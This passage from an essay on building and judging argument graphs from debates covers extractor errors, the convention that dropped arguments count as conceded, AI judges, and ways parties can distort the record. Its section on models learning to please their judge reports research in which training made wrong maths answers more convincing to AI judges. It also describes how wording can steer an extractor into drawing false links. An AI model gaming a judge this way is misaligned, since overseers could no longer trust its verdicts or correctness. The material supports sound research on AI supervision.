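Links, like the one from A2 to B2, are harder to trace because they are inferences and don't appear in any one passage. For each link, the extractor would need to quote the text at both ends and say in a sentence why one answers the other. Bhargava and colleagues' models gave a reason for each unit, but the format had no place for a reason for each link. The researchers also didn't test whether traced text helps people find mistakes.

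They did test an automatic format check. When a model's output was malformed, the system described the problem and let the model try again. In one set-up on QT30, this raised the share of usable outputs from 50% to 100%. The check is useful, but a correctly formatted graph can still have arrows in the wrong places.

### Confidence scores

An extractor can also output a confidence level for each link. In the study that included GPT-5.2, taking a vote across several wordings of the same question and using the models' stated confidence typically improved results by two to eight percentage points. The task was to label texts as for or against a given thesis, so the gain may not carry over to finding links.

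Baba and Chudziak's system rechecks doubtful links in student essays by debating them. Rechecking the least certain 14% of pairs raised the F1 for attacks from 0.38 to 0.43. But raising the confidence threshold from 70% to 75% increased the share of rechecked pairs to 48%, and the F1 for attacks fell to 0.37. The model had apparently given 828 pairs nearly the same confidence. Such closely bunched scores make it hard to choose a threshold that will work on another set of debates.

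Confidence scores also don't help with a pair that the system never considered. *LLM-INSTRUCT at UZH Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system that looks for a paragraph's targets only within one paragraph of it and among the six other candidates most similar in meaning. This keeps the number of comparisons manageable, but the filter may miss a reply to something said much earlier in quite different words. The published test data didn't include the correct links, so the paper doesn't report how many the filter missed.

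### Graphs that keep the doubt

The extractor can mark a link as uncertain instead of deciding whether it is present. This produces an incomplete graph, and the calculation runs once for each way of settling the uncertain links. An argument that wins in every run is safe, and one that wins in only some runs depends on the uncertain links. If the only doubt in the bus debate is whether A2 attacks B2, then A0 wins in one run and loses in the other, so the result to report is that the verdict depends on that link.

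In a probabilistic graph, each uncertain link has a probability, and the probability that A0 wins is the sum of the probabilities of all versions of the graph in which it wins. The formulas above are a simple case, with the same *r* for every link. The result depends on how accurate the link probabilities are, which is a problem if they come from a model whose confidence scores bunch together.

Besides having uncertain links, an argument structure can be incomplete because nobody has backed up some of its premises. *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. In its example, someone doubts the reliability of carbon dioxide measurements without giving evidence. Under some earlier methods, this objection would have no effect because it doesn't rest on established facts.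 Under the paper's method, it can still weaken the argument it attacks. In the bus debate, A2 could therefore carry some weight before anyone has shown that the buses will last six years. But the method takes the links as given, so it wouldn't help if the extractor had failed to connect A2 to B2.

Gradual semantics can soften the effect of a missed link, though not always usefully. Cunningham and colleagues give every proposal a starting strength of 0.5 and every argument from a speaker 0.2. Under their rule, attackers with combined strength *v* reduce an argument that has no supporters from strength *s* to *s*(1 − *v*). Two attackers with strengths *v* and *w* combine to *v* + *w* − *vw*. Each answer in the bus debate therefore lowers an objection from 0.2 to 0.16, and the two objections together lower A0 from 0.5 to 0.353.

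| What the extractor does with A2 | Strength of A0 |
|---|---|
| Records it correctly as an attack on B2 | 0.353 |
| Misses the link | 0.336 |
| Records it as support for B2 | 0.269 |
| Records it as support for A0 | 0.436 |

Missing the link now lowers A's score very little, because A's answer about fuel savings adds only 0.017. Labels matter more here than under grounded semantics, which ignores support links. Labelling A2 as support for B2 lowers A's score about five times as much as leaving it out. Labelling it as support for A0, an understandable mistake, gives A a higher score than the correct graph does.

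### Checking the links that could change the result

Baba and Chudziak's system rechecks the links it is least sure of. To get a correct verdict, it makes more sense to check links that are both doubtful and important. Suppose A gives a further answer to B1, that other cities run electric buses through colder winters (A3), and the extractor reports the confidence levels below. If these levels are accurate and independent, A0 has a 62% chance of winning before any checks.

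| Link | Confidence | A0's chance if the link is real | A0's chance if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 → B1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| A2 → B2 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| B2 → A0 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| A1 → B1 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| B1 → A0 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The link from A3 is the most doubtful, but checking it would be almost pointless because A1 already answers B1. The verdict depends almost entirely on the link from A2 to B2, so a person with time to read only one passage should read the one that link was extracted from.

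This still covers only the links the extractor has listed. To catch missed replies, a checker can start from each objection that seems to defeat A0 and search the other side's later turns for an answer. For B2 that means reading two sentences, and even in a long debate it is far less work than comparing every pair. A language model could do the search, since "Does anything here answer the point about cost?" is a much narrower request than one for the whole graph. None of the studies above tested this, so its benefit is still a guess.

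A checker who looks only for missing answers will keep finding reasons to accept A0, so when A0 seems to win, someone also has to look for objections that the extractor missed.

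## Whether an unanswered argument counts as conceded

Failing to answer an argument can decide a debate because many judges treat silence as a concession. By convention in American competitive debate, a judge accepts a dropped, or unanswered, argument as true for that debate if it was complete when the debater made it and the same side extends it in later speeches. A complete argument usually has a claim, a reason to believe it and some explanation of why it matters.

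The *General Debate Judge Guide*, an undated handout for tournament judges, treats an unanswered argument as conceded even when the judge personally disagrees with it. Debaters have to answer at the first opportunity, so a reply that comes a speech late doesn't undo the concession. The side that made the argument must briefly restate it in each of its later speeches, and the judge disregards anything missing from the final speeches. If A never answers the point about cost, B still has to say at the end that electric buses cost twice as much.

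Accepting an argument is separate from deciding how much it matters. The guide tells judges that a team that drops an argument loses only that argument, and that the teams must then show which of the arguments they won matter most. If A drops the point about cost, the judge accepts that electric buses cost twice as much, but A can still argue that cleaner air is worth the money. A also concedes only what B said. B never claimed that the city couldn't afford the buses, so A's silence doesn't concede that.

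### The exceptions judges make

Judges disagree about what an argument needs to count as conceded when the other side doesn't answer it. Many explain in published statements how they decide debates. In one collection, *Judge Philosophies*, John Loo of San Diego State University says that if an argument is "said and extended", he will consider it true unless someone refutes it. Doug Fraleigh of Fresno State warns in the same collection that a very minimally developed argument may not persuade him even if the other side drops it.

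The most common exception is for arguments without a reason. In *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, the debate coach Bryce Piotrowski imagines a team claiming that large data centres use so much water that they will destroy the environment and cause extinction. The team gives no evidence, and its opponents never reply but are otherwise winning. Piotrowski thinks that a judge who votes for the opponents has already accepted that silence doesn't concede everything. He then shortens the claim step by step to "Data centers → extinction!", and says that at some point every reasonable judge stops counting it as an argument. His own test is whether he could explain the claim, the reason and its importance back to the debaters without adding reasoning of his own.

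Engel (2021), in *Tech and Truth*, distinguishes a weak reason from a missing one. If a debater says that Russia's economy will collapse and that Putin will then launch nuclear weapons at China, the debater has to explain how the first would lead to the second. Engel would leave a weak explanation for the opponent to attack, but would ignore the argument if there were no explanation, because an opponent can't refute reasoning that nobody has given.

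Many judges also discount trivial voting issues. A voting issue is a point that a debater says should decide the round by itself. Engel's example is "Vote aff because the sky is blue", and a team that ignores it concedes at most that the sky is blue. A comment on the blog Decorabilia (2011) quotes a guide from the National Forensic League (now the National Speech & Debate Association), which tells judges to look at the central questions of the resolution rather than at insignificant drops. But some judges give drops more weight. A former University of Oregon debater, in another set of *Judge Philosophies*, usually wants complaints about the rules to be fully developed, but seems to relax this when the other side has dropped one completely.

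An argument may also have an answer elsewhere on the flow. Suppose A says, while discussing winter, that even with a spare battery the buses would soon pay for themselves. This answers the point about cost, but the space beside that point is still blank. According to Engel, judges who care most about whether arguments are true tend to count such answers even when the debater never points out the connection. A stricter judge would wait for A to do so. Counting the answer avoids treating an answered point as conceded, but the judge may then credit A with a reply that A never had in mind.

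Some judges won't accept a plain falsehood even if it goes unanswered. Under the judging manual of the World Universities Debating Championship, WUDC (2023), judges should think like an "ordinary intelligent voter", who considers only what the debaters present, except claims that contradict common knowledge or are wildly implausible.

### The case for the convention

The convention limits the influence of the judge's own opinions. Without it, a judge who disliked diesel buses could supply the answer that A forgot to give. Debaters often don't choose their side, and the *General Debate Judge Guide* leaves it to the opposing team to point out mistakes. Adam Testerman, in another collection of *Judge Philosophies*, aims to involve himself as little as possible. He says he will always vote for arguments he thinks are stupid if a team wins them, though he expects them to come with reasons. Loo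 goes further and says that debate is a competitive game, not a search for truth.

The convention also forces debaters to answer each other's arguments. Without it, A could ignore the hardest objection and keep repeating the point about fuel savings, while B would have to keep proving a point that nobody disputed. Under the convention, B can restate that point in a sentence and use the rest of the speech for the real disagreements.

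Decisions also become more predictable, because debaters can check their own flows before the last speech and see which points they have lost. Piotrowski would object that this is less neutral than it looks, because judges who pride themselves on staying out of the debate often complete a fragmentary argument by reading evidence the debater skipped or drawing on their own knowledge. He is right that somebody has to decide what counts as an argument. Judges' published philosophies help by telling debaters in advance roughly what a judge will accept as one.

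### Twelve arguments in two minutes

The convention also rewards "spreading" (a blend of "speed" and "reading"), which means talking extremely fast to make more arguments than the other side can answer. Answering an argument often takes longer than making one, because the speaker has to identify the argument and then explain what is wrong with it.

Suppose B has two minutes and makes twelve arguments of ten seconds each. A also has two minutes but needs 20 seconds per answer, so A can answer six and must drop the other six. In general, if both speeches last T seconds, an argument takes *a* seconds and an answer takes *r*, then the number of drops is

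```
T/a − T/r
```

Longer speeches don't help, and neither does faster talking by both sides:

| Situation | Arguments made | Arguments answered | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes each, as above | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Four minutes each | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Two minutes each, both talking twice as fast | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Two minutes each, with one 30-second answer for every four arguments | 12 | 12 | 0 |
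| Two minutes each, but every argument needs a reason and takes 20 seconds | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A will presumably answer the six most dangerous arguments and drop those it considers weakest. The convention then treats the dropped arguments as proven, while the stronger six remain in dispute. B can wait to see which arguments A drops and extend the most useful ones.

Grouping works when several arguments share a flaw. Three 30-second answers would deal with all twelve and leave A half a minute to spare. A debater writing for Ethos Debate, a site about competitive debating, describes facing an opponent who condensed a whole speech into three points. The debater told the judges which responses the opponent had dropped, expected to win, and lost 2–1. Each dropped response had taken only about fifteen seconds and consisted of a short label and a one-sentence reason, too little to persuade the majority.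 This is one round, described by the loser, but it shows that judges can accept that a response was dropped and still give it little weight.

Another post, Ethos Debate's *dont drop dropped arguments*, says that time limits make it unreasonable to expect debaters to answer every argument, and advises them to mention only the unanswered arguments that could affect the result.

Requiring reasons makes each argument slower to deliver, which removes much of the advantage. It can also change how debaters prepare, since they write what judges reward. Piotrowski quotes a case he heard at the 2026 Tournament of Champions in which one complete statement was "Increased artillery 17-fold." But A still has to guess which arguments the judge will ignore as incomplete, and if A skips one that the judge counts, A concedes it.

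Silence in these rounds may therefore mean only that time ran out. Word limits create the same problem in debates between AIs. Carro and colleagues set a word limit and told each debater never to concede, so a transcript may not show whether a debater had no answer or just no room for one.

### The same default in an attack graph

Grounded semantics also accepts an unattacked argument, but it doesn't apply the convention's conditions. If an extractor turned "Data centers → extinction!" into a node and nobody attacked it, grounded semantics would accept it.

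To reproduce the convention, somebody would first have to remove from the graph any arguments that were incomplete, that came too late for the other side to answer, or that their own side didn't extend. A program can easily check the order of the speeches, but deciding whether an argument was complete requires reading it.

The calculation also merges acceptance with importance. If A drops the point about cost, B2 is accepted, so A0 is rejected and B wins. A human judge could accept B2 and still vote for A because of the cleaner air. The graph can allow for this if it separates the price from the conclusion that B draws from it:

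```
C (cleaner air is worth the extra cost)  →  B3 (the extra cost makes them a bad buy)  →  A0 (buy electric buses)
```

B2 now states only the price and attacks nothing, so A can concede it and still defeat B3. Without this separation, if B makes twelve quick arguments that all attack A0 and A answers six of them, any one of the six unanswered arguments is enough to defeat A0.

### Unanswered allegations in American courts

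US civil procedure has a similar rule. A federal lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations in numbered paragraphs, and the defendant files an answer. Under Rule 8(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant who must respond to an allegation and doesn't deny it has admitted it.

The rule has exceptions that resemble those in debate. It doesn't apply to the amount of damages, so a defendant who stays silent can admit causing an injury without admitting how much money is due. A debate judge can similarly accept an argument and still decide how much weight to give it. If the rules don't require a response, the court treats the allegation as denied, much as debate judges reject new arguments in the last speech. Courts also generally hold that a defendant who never responds admits the facts in the complaint but not its legal conclusions.

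The pleading rules make it easy to avoid an accidental admission. A defendant usually has three weeks to answer and can deny a paragraph in one word. A defendant who doesn't know whether an allegation is true can say so, which counts as a denial. Someone who overlooks a paragraph can ask to amend the answer, and judges are supposed to allow this freely when justice requires it. Silence is therefore fairly good evidence that the defendant doesn't dispute the point. It is weaker evidence in a debate, where a speaker may have two minutes to answer twelve arguments and none of these protections.

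A debate format could borrow the one-word denial by letting debater A list the arguments it disputes but has no time to discuss. The judge would assess these on their merits instead of treating them as conceded. Because A could deny every argument without explanation, a denial should only prevent the concession, not count as a refutation.

### What AI judges are told about drops

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* used different rules on dropped arguments for debaters and AI judges. The researchers told the debaters that they had to address every major opposing argument, that "dropped arguments are considered conceded", and that late replies to early arguments would count for less. The judges, however, were told to first assess a dropped argument's strength "as if it had not been dropped", going by its logic and evidence, rather than to accept it as true. They then had to consider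 whether failing to answer it significantly weakened the silent side's case.

The judges' version is more sensible than the one the debaters received, because a baseless claim gains no support from going unanswered, though ignoring a strong argument can still count against a side. However, the prompt defines a dropped argument as any claim with no response. The debaters wrote their final speeches at the same time, so neither could answer a point the other first raised there, and a judge who followed the definition literally would count that point as dropped.

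The study was about the debaters' confidence and didn't test whether the judges followed this instruction. Six AI judges, two copies each of three models, decided 60 debates. They were unanimous in only 23, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates for no clear reason. Without verdicts from human experts, there is no way to tell which judges were right.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether AI judges notice unanswered arguments or reward them, so the evidence is indirect. Roush and colleagues report that their AI judge's explanations often praised their system for answering its opponent line by line. The system won 17 of the 20 debates, but the judge also praised its evidence, so the line-by-line answers may not be why it won. In the Debatrix tests, GPT-4 preferred the team that spoke last. This is consistent with rewarding unanswered arguments, but it could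 also be a simple preference for recent text.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by taking a finished debate, replacing one reply with irrelevant text of the same length, and seeing whether the verdict changes. A good judge should react more when the replaced reply answered a strong argument than when it answered a silly one.

The wording of the judge's instructions may matter most when nobody replies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with a format in which one AI argues to the judge unopposed. When the researchers replaced a sceptically worded judge prompt with a simpler one, debate's advantage over the single speaker shrank by 0.067 in macro F1 with a 35-billion-parameter judge, mostly because the judge did better with the single speaker. The advantage shrank by only 0.014 with a 122-billion-parameter judge. Scores for full debates hardly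 changed with either judge. Telling a weak judge to be sceptical can therefore make it less accurate when claims go unanswered, though the prompts varied general scepticism and did not test a rule about dropped arguments.

Some research gives silence no weight. In one of the set-ups in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice presents a solution to a mathematics problem and her opponent Bob doesn't appear in the transcript. The judge decides only whether Alice's original answer is correct, and must mark her solution wrong if she relies on an advanced result without proving it, even though nobody has challenged it. Under such a rule, the lack of a reply is at most evidence about whether an argument is true. This suits research on supervising AI systems, where a false answer does harm even if the other side argued badly against it.

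### When a program keeps the record

Silence is reliable evidence of concession only if the record accurately shows which arguments went unanswered. If an extractor misses the link from A2 to B2, a judge who applies the convention treats the point about cost as conceded, even though A's answer is in the transcript.

Missed replies also weaken the evidence from genuine silence. Suppose debaters leave 40% of good arguments unanswered but only 5% of bad ones, because bad arguments are easier to refute. An argument without a reply is then eight times as likely to have come from the good group, if there are equal numbers of each. Now suppose the extractor misses some replies, equally often for good and bad arguments. These are the chances that an apparently dropped argument is good:

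| Share of replies that the extractor finds | Chance that an apparently dropped argument is good |
|---|---|
| All | 89% |
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.22 | 52% |

The 40% and 5% are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Silence is strong evidence when the records are perfect. At a recall of 0.22, which Bhargava and colleagues measured for one model on *Question Time*, silence barely changes the initial 50% chance that an argument is true. The convention would still treat every one of these arguments as true.

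### Confirming drops or discounting them

One remedy is to confirm drops with both sides before the verdict. The program would show each debater the opposing arguments it has recorded as unanswered, and the debater could either accept each drop or quote a passage from the transcript that answers the argument. In the bus debate, A would quote "Fuel savings repay the difference in six years", and the program would add the missing link. Debaters could quote only from the transcript, because a fresh reply would be a new argument after the last speech.

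This takes much less work than checking the whole graph, and it relies on the debaters, who know best what they meant to answer. Barnes and colleagues built something similar into their format, where debaters had to concede or challenge every objection. But A has an incentive to quote something for every item on the list, even when the quote doesn't answer it. B should therefore be able to dispute the match, and the judge would settle it by reading the two passages.

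The alternative is to keep the unanswered argument but lower its weight, which is useful for old transcripts, where nobody is available to confirm anything. Too large a reduction would reward silence. Under the rule that Cunningham and colleagues use, a speaker's argument starts with a strength of 0.2, and one answer lowers it to 0.16. If the program cut every unanswered argument by 30%, to 0.14, A would do better by ignoring an objection than by answering it.

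A safer method is to average the two possibilities. If there is a 30% chance that the record has missed an answer, the objection's strength should be

```
0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.188
```

The discounted strength always falls between that of an answered argument and that of an unanswered one, so a debater never does better by not replying. But the discount only reduces the error, since a debater who did answer still gets less credit than the answer deserves, and one who didn't gets some credit for an answer that doesn't exist. Grounded semantics can't use the discount because it has no partial strengths. Asking the debaters is better when they are available.

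## Who controls the structure and how each party can distort it

Asking A and B to confirm each drop gives them a say over one part of the record, the list of unanswered arguments. The rest of the record involves separate decisions. Somebody has to split the prose into arguments, word a short label for each, choose its target and set its type, and at some point close the record so that nobody can add to it. The formats give these powers to different people:

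| Power | Extraction | Flowing | Declared nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split or merge arguments | Extractor | Judge, guided by the debaters' numbering | Author, though a moderator may insist on a split |
| Word the short label | Extractor | Judge, often copying the debater's tag | Author, then any editors |
| Choose the target | Extractor | Judge, guided by signposts | Author |
| Set the type | Extractor | Judge, mostly by choosing a column | Author |
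| Declare an argument unanswered | Extractor, by finding no reply | Judge, from a blank space | Software, from the target fields |
| Close the record | Whoever runs the extractor | Judge, within the rules on new arguments | Whoever sets the deadline |

When a program extracts the argument structure, almost everything depends on that program and therefore on whoever wrote its instructions. A judge who builds the structure from notes, known as flowing, has nearly the same powers and also picks the winner. When debaters declare their own nodes, they have full control over their own entries and none over their opponent's until a moderator steps in.

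Under gradual semantics, a party can also have the power to set each argument's starting strength. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, describe a system in which AI agents argue about how to label industrial data, for example which sensor an obscure name refers to. In the open-source software they build on, the agent that writes an argument also scores it. Debaters with that power would presumably give their own arguments the highest score. Akhtar and Freeman suggest that a separate model could do the scoring.

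### Splitting, misfiling and writing for the program

B can turn one objection into five. Instead of saying once that electric buses cost twice as much, B could say that each one costs as much as two diesel buses, that the same budget buys half as many, that the city would have to borrow twice as much, that every replacement would cost double, and that taxpayers would pay twice over. A's point about fuel savings answers all of these about equally well, but only if somebody records that it does. Under the rule that Cunningham and colleagues use, with starting strengths of 0.5 for the proposal and 0.2 for everything else, splitting has these effects:

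| Record | Grounded verdict on A0 | Strength of A0 |
|---|---|---|
| One objection about cost, which A2 attacks | Accepted | 0.353 |
| Five objections about cost, all of which A2 attacks | Accepted | 0.176 |
| Five objections about cost, with A2 attacking only the first | Rejected | 0.145 |

Under grounded semantics, repeating an argument adds no weight, but each copy still needs an answer. Under gradual semantics, each copy counts as extra evidence, so A0 loses half its strength even when the graph shows that A has answered all five copies.

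The formula in Akhtar and Freeman's system would reward splitting even more. It gives an argument with a starting score of 0 and no links a strength of 0.5, and arguments for the same answer reinforce one another. Five such arguments for one answer would total about 3.5, while a rival answer with a single argument that started with a perfect score would total 0.73. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that adding or removing an argument can matter more than a modest change in its score. They say a working system should first screen out arguments whose sources don't apply to the case.

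A judge or program could merge B's five copies, or give each a strength of 0.044 so that together they count as much as one argument at 0.2. But debaters can abuse merging too. Suppose B objects separately that the buses cost twice as much and that the depot will need chargers. A would want these merged into one point about cost, because the fuel savings would then seem to answer both, even though A's six-year figure leaves out the chargers.

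A debater can also gain by filing a reply as a fresh claim. Suppose A answers the winter objection twice, with the trial result (A1) and with the experience of colder cities (A3). B replies that last winter was mild (M), which damages A1 but leaves A3 standing. If B presents M as a new reason not to buy the buses, the arrow goes straight to the proposal:

```
Filed as a reply:      M → A1,  with A3 → B1 → A0     A0 accepted
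Filed as a new claim:  M → A0                         A0 rejected
```

A can restore the result by answering M, if A still has a speech left.

With an extractor, the program chooses the target, but debaters can steer it through their wording. A might say, "This disposes of both objections, winter and cost. Last winter's trial lost only 8% of range." The trial has nothing to do with cost, but an extractor that relies on explicit signals could well draw arrows from it to both B1 and B2. A would then win without mentioning fuel savings. A rule against such sentences would be hard to write, because honest debaters use signposts too.

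### What happens when a model learns to please its judge

Human debaters might discover a few such tricks, but an AI system that trains on thousands of debates could discover many more, without anyone intending it to.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on a language model acting as a judge. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training pushed it towards answers it had accepted. On a test set of 1,319 problems, the wrong answers became more convincing to the judge, whose acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

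They also convinced judges that were not used in the training. A Llama model's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%. In Zhou's oracle test, training instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the judge was the cause.

In another experiment, which required no training, a model wrote 16 programs for each coding problem and a judge picked its favourite. The gap between the judge's approval rate and the real success rate was 59 percentage points, up from 20 with a single program, while the success rate barely changed. A debater could do much the same by drafting 16 versions of a speech, running the extractor on each, and delivering the one that produces the best graph.

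That part of the result should carry over to extractors, since any fixed program that affects who wins gives debaters a reason to search for wording it misreads. The size of the effect may not carry over. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length, and the gap was only about nine points in a test where the model could reason and got most answers right. An extractor also doesn't have to decide whether fuel savings repay the cost in six years, only whether A offered this as an answer to B2, which anyone can check against the transcript. Zhou treats debate as a separate case because it has an opponent with a reason to point out a false link.

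The remedy is harder to apply to extraction. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but one made to write down its own answer before comparing accepted only about 1%. This worked because each problem had one correct answer, which the judge could usually find. An extractor has no single correct graph to write down. Before reading A's speech, it could list what a reply to B2 would have to address, which might stop it from accepting the winter trial as an answer about cost. This may not work as well, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future research.

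### Judges and the blank slate

A judge who flows can change the result with a single entry. Suppose A never mentions fuel savings, but the judge knows that electric buses are cheap to run and writes "saves on fuel" beside B2, B's point about cost. That entry adds an arrow that nobody argued for and changes A0 from rejected to accepted. Leaving B2 off her flow because she finds complaints about cost petty would have the same effect.

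Some judges announce which arguments they will ignore. The Free Press quotes the published statement of a former national champion who describes herself as a Marxist-Leninist-Maoist. She says she will no longer evaluate or vote for arguments she considers "capitalist-imperialist". This amounts to deleting nodes from the argument structure before the calculation starts. Debaters who read the statement in time can at least avoid those arguments.

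Many American judges aim for the opposite, which debaters call the "blank slate" or *tabula rasa*. They try to set aside their own knowledge and opinions and let the debaters settle even the standards for deciding the round. Mahoney defends this principle in *Judge Intervention*, arguing that judges in one college debate association should not impose their views on debates. Cory Freivogel, a coach at McKendree University, holds a strong version of it in *Judge Philosophies*. He says that if an argument has a claim and a reason, it isn't for him to decide whether the reason is any good. If the other side concedes the argument, he treats it as true "no matter how stupid or abhorrent" it is.

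But Freivogel also says that he will judge the likelihood and size of a harm himself if the debaters don't compare them. He has to name a winner, and the speeches may not settle what matters most. So a blank-slate judge can let the debaters decide how the arguments connect, but sometimes has to decide how much weight each one gets.

In the same collection, Chad Meadows of Western Kentucky University is much more willing to intervene. He counts an answer wherever it appears on the flow, and typically prefers good evidence that nobody explained well to bad evidence with an excellent explanation. This rewards research, but it also means that he, rather than the debater, works out what the evidence shows.

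Piotrowski's complaint about supposedly neutral judges who complete fragmentary arguments also applies to how they keep the flow. *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* describes judges who write down only the tags and authors' names in the opening speeches, then fill in the reasons from what a later speaker says. The flow then shows a complete argument where the opponents heard only a fragment, so the opponents seem to have dropped it. Piotrowski's rule against adding missing reasons seems a good one for keeping a flow, whatever one thinks about how to reach the verdict.

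Debaters don't always expect judges to set aside their prior beliefs. Snider tells students facing more traditional or inexperienced judges to assume that those judges accept conventional wisdom and to argue from there.

### Biased extractors and tidy facilitators

An extractor may have a bias that nobody knows about, whereas a judge's preferences are at least familiar and debaters can ask about them. Suppose the extractor tends to discard objections and replies that contain no figures. In the bus debate it would drop "Batteries fail in winter" and keep the other replies, so A0 would survive even if A had never mentioned the trial. A and B would see one missing sentence, which looks like an ordinary mistake. Over hundreds of debates, the same bias would favour debaters who argue with numbers over those who argue from principle or personal experience.

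An overall accuracy score can hide this. An extractor that misses 10% of each side's replies has the same average as one that misses 20% of one side's and none of the other's. A better check would be to run the extractor on pairs of debates that differ only in style. In one version B says that batteries fail in winter, and in the other that they lose 40% of their range. If the extractor drops the first objection but keeps the second, it has a bias that would be almost impossible to spot in a single debate.

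Facilitators and moderators can distort a record while trying to make it clearer. In dialogue mapping, a method that Jeff Conklin developed from IBIS, a facilitator listens to a meeting and builds the map on a screen that everybody can see. The screen lets speakers object at once if the wording is wrong, but it doesn't make the facilitator's choices neutral. One natural way to tidy the bus debate is to replace the proposal with an open question, "What kind of buses should the city buy?", and list diesel buses (D0) as a rival answer:

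```
Before:  A1 → B1 → A0,  A2 → B2 → A0        A0 accepted
After:   the same links, plus A0 ↔ D0       neither A0 nor D0 accepted
```

A has still answered both objections, but the rival proposals now attack each other, and the grounded rule doesn't break ties. To win, A would need an argument against diesel buses, which the original question didn't require. The open question may well be the better one for a city to discuss, but switching to it halfway through gives A more to prove, and a group satisfied with a neat map might not notice.

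Rewording one label can do similar damage. If a moderator changes "They cost twice as much" to "They cost more to buy", A's fuel savings no longer contradict it, and a later editor might remove the arrow from A2. Kialo's moderators, who have views of their own, can make such changes. Keeping the author's original words next to the edited ones would let readers see the change.

### A graph that the user can contest

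Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system that lets people challenge the graph behind a verdict. A language model writes an argument for a claim and an argument against it, and rates how convincing each one is. In a larger version, it also writes arguments for and against those two, making seven nodes with the claim itself. A formula called DF-QuAD then combines the ratings. If the claim starts at *v*, and its supporters and attackers have combined strengths *s* and *a*, its final strength is

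```
v + (1 − v)(s − a)    if s is larger
v − v(a − s)          if a is larger
```

(If *s* and *a* are equal, the claim stays at *v*.) The system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

One of their examples is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model rated the supporting argument 0.85 and the opposing one 0.70, and the claim came out at 0.75, which means it must have started at about 0.71. Even if a user showed that the opposing argument deserved a 1, the claim would fall only to 0.60 and still count as true. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, the same change would lower it to 0.425, and it would count as false. Setting the starting strength can therefore matter more than any single argument.

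The claim's starting score also affects accuracy. On a set of medical claims, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time when it used two arguments and set the starting score itself, but only 74% when the claim started at 0.5. Asking it directly whether the claim was true gave 85%. Much of the system's accuracy on these claims seems to come from GPT-4o's initial opinion, which has no argument behind it in the graph.

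Freedman and colleagues proved that challenges can't backfire. Raising the rating of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the rating of an argument against it never increases that strength. Similar rules hold for adding arguments. Someone arguing with a chatbot has no such guarantee. However, a challenge may have no effect, for example when someone adds an attack and another already has a strength of 1.

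In Freedman and colleagues' demonstration, the system wrongly labelled a claim false, and lowering the rating of a fallacious opposing argument from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict. But the proof applies equally to a mistaken user, who could produce a false verdict just as easily by marking down a sound argument. Freedman and colleagues had not yet tested the system with human users, so the evidence covers its accuracy and mathematics but not whether people make good corrections.

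Both sides in a debate would want to make corrections. If A could set the ratings of B1 and B2 to zero, A0's strength would rise from 0.353 to 0.5 without A saying anything new. Debaters should therefore be able to challenge a rating or a link but not change it themselves.

Some tools can calculate which changes would produce a desired result. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) give each link a weight and adjust the weights step by step until the main claim reaches a chosen strength. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) describes how to find changes to the arguments' starting strengths instead. Yin and colleagues tested their method on artificial graphs and found that it worked well. In film recommendation, one of their examples, starting from the desired result makes sense because the user's taste is the standard.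 In a debate, the same approach would let a dishonest moderator start from a verdict and look for an inconspicuous way to reach it.

On the bus graph, a small change to the weight of the arrow from B1 to A0 affects A0's strength four times as much as an equal change to the weight of the arrow from A1 to B1. A moderator who wanted to raise A0's strength would therefore gain more by marking down the relevance of B's objection than by strengthening A's answer. A checker can use the same figures to decide which edits to review.

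### Reviewers, approval and limits

Akhtar and Freeman give one expert, called a steward, the right to contest. Once the AI agents have made their arguments, the steward can accept, reject, change or add arguments, and the system recalculates the scores each time. No decision takes effect until the review ends. Rejected arguments and the original wording of changed ones stay in the record, and each argument must have a cited source. Anyone can later recompute the result from the stored arguments without running a language model again.

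The steward has a lot of power. Any argument the steward adds starts at 0.85, however weak it is. In an invented warranty case, the scores first point to a faulty sensor as the cause, but after the steward's changes they point to a linkage. The record shows who made each change but can't prevent a bad one. Akhtar and Freeman also worry about the opposite problem, a reviewer who approves everything with one click and leaves no trace of what they checked. Their examples illustrate the procedure but don't measure whether it leads to better decisions.

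An alternative for debates is to have both sides approve the graph before anyone judges it. Each side has a strong reason to look for missing links whose absence hurts it, so neither should simply click "approve". But requiring approval gives the losing side a veto. If B refuses to accept the arrow from A2 to B2, and the program then treats the link as uncertain, B has turned a clear loss into an undecided result without giving anything up. Letting each side dispute only a few links would help, because B would have to save its challenges for links that matter. The judge could then settle each dispute, as she would for a disputed drop. This is a proposal, and the limit would need testing, since one set too low would leave real errors in place.

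Comparing two extractors doesn't require the debaters' cooperation, and a person can check the transcript wherever the graphs differ. Zhou's results are a reason for caution about the parts where the graphs agree. A panel of three judges from different model families accepted an answer only if all three did, but it still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training. All three accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. Two extractors could likewise both miss A's reply about "the difference" because both look for the word "cost".

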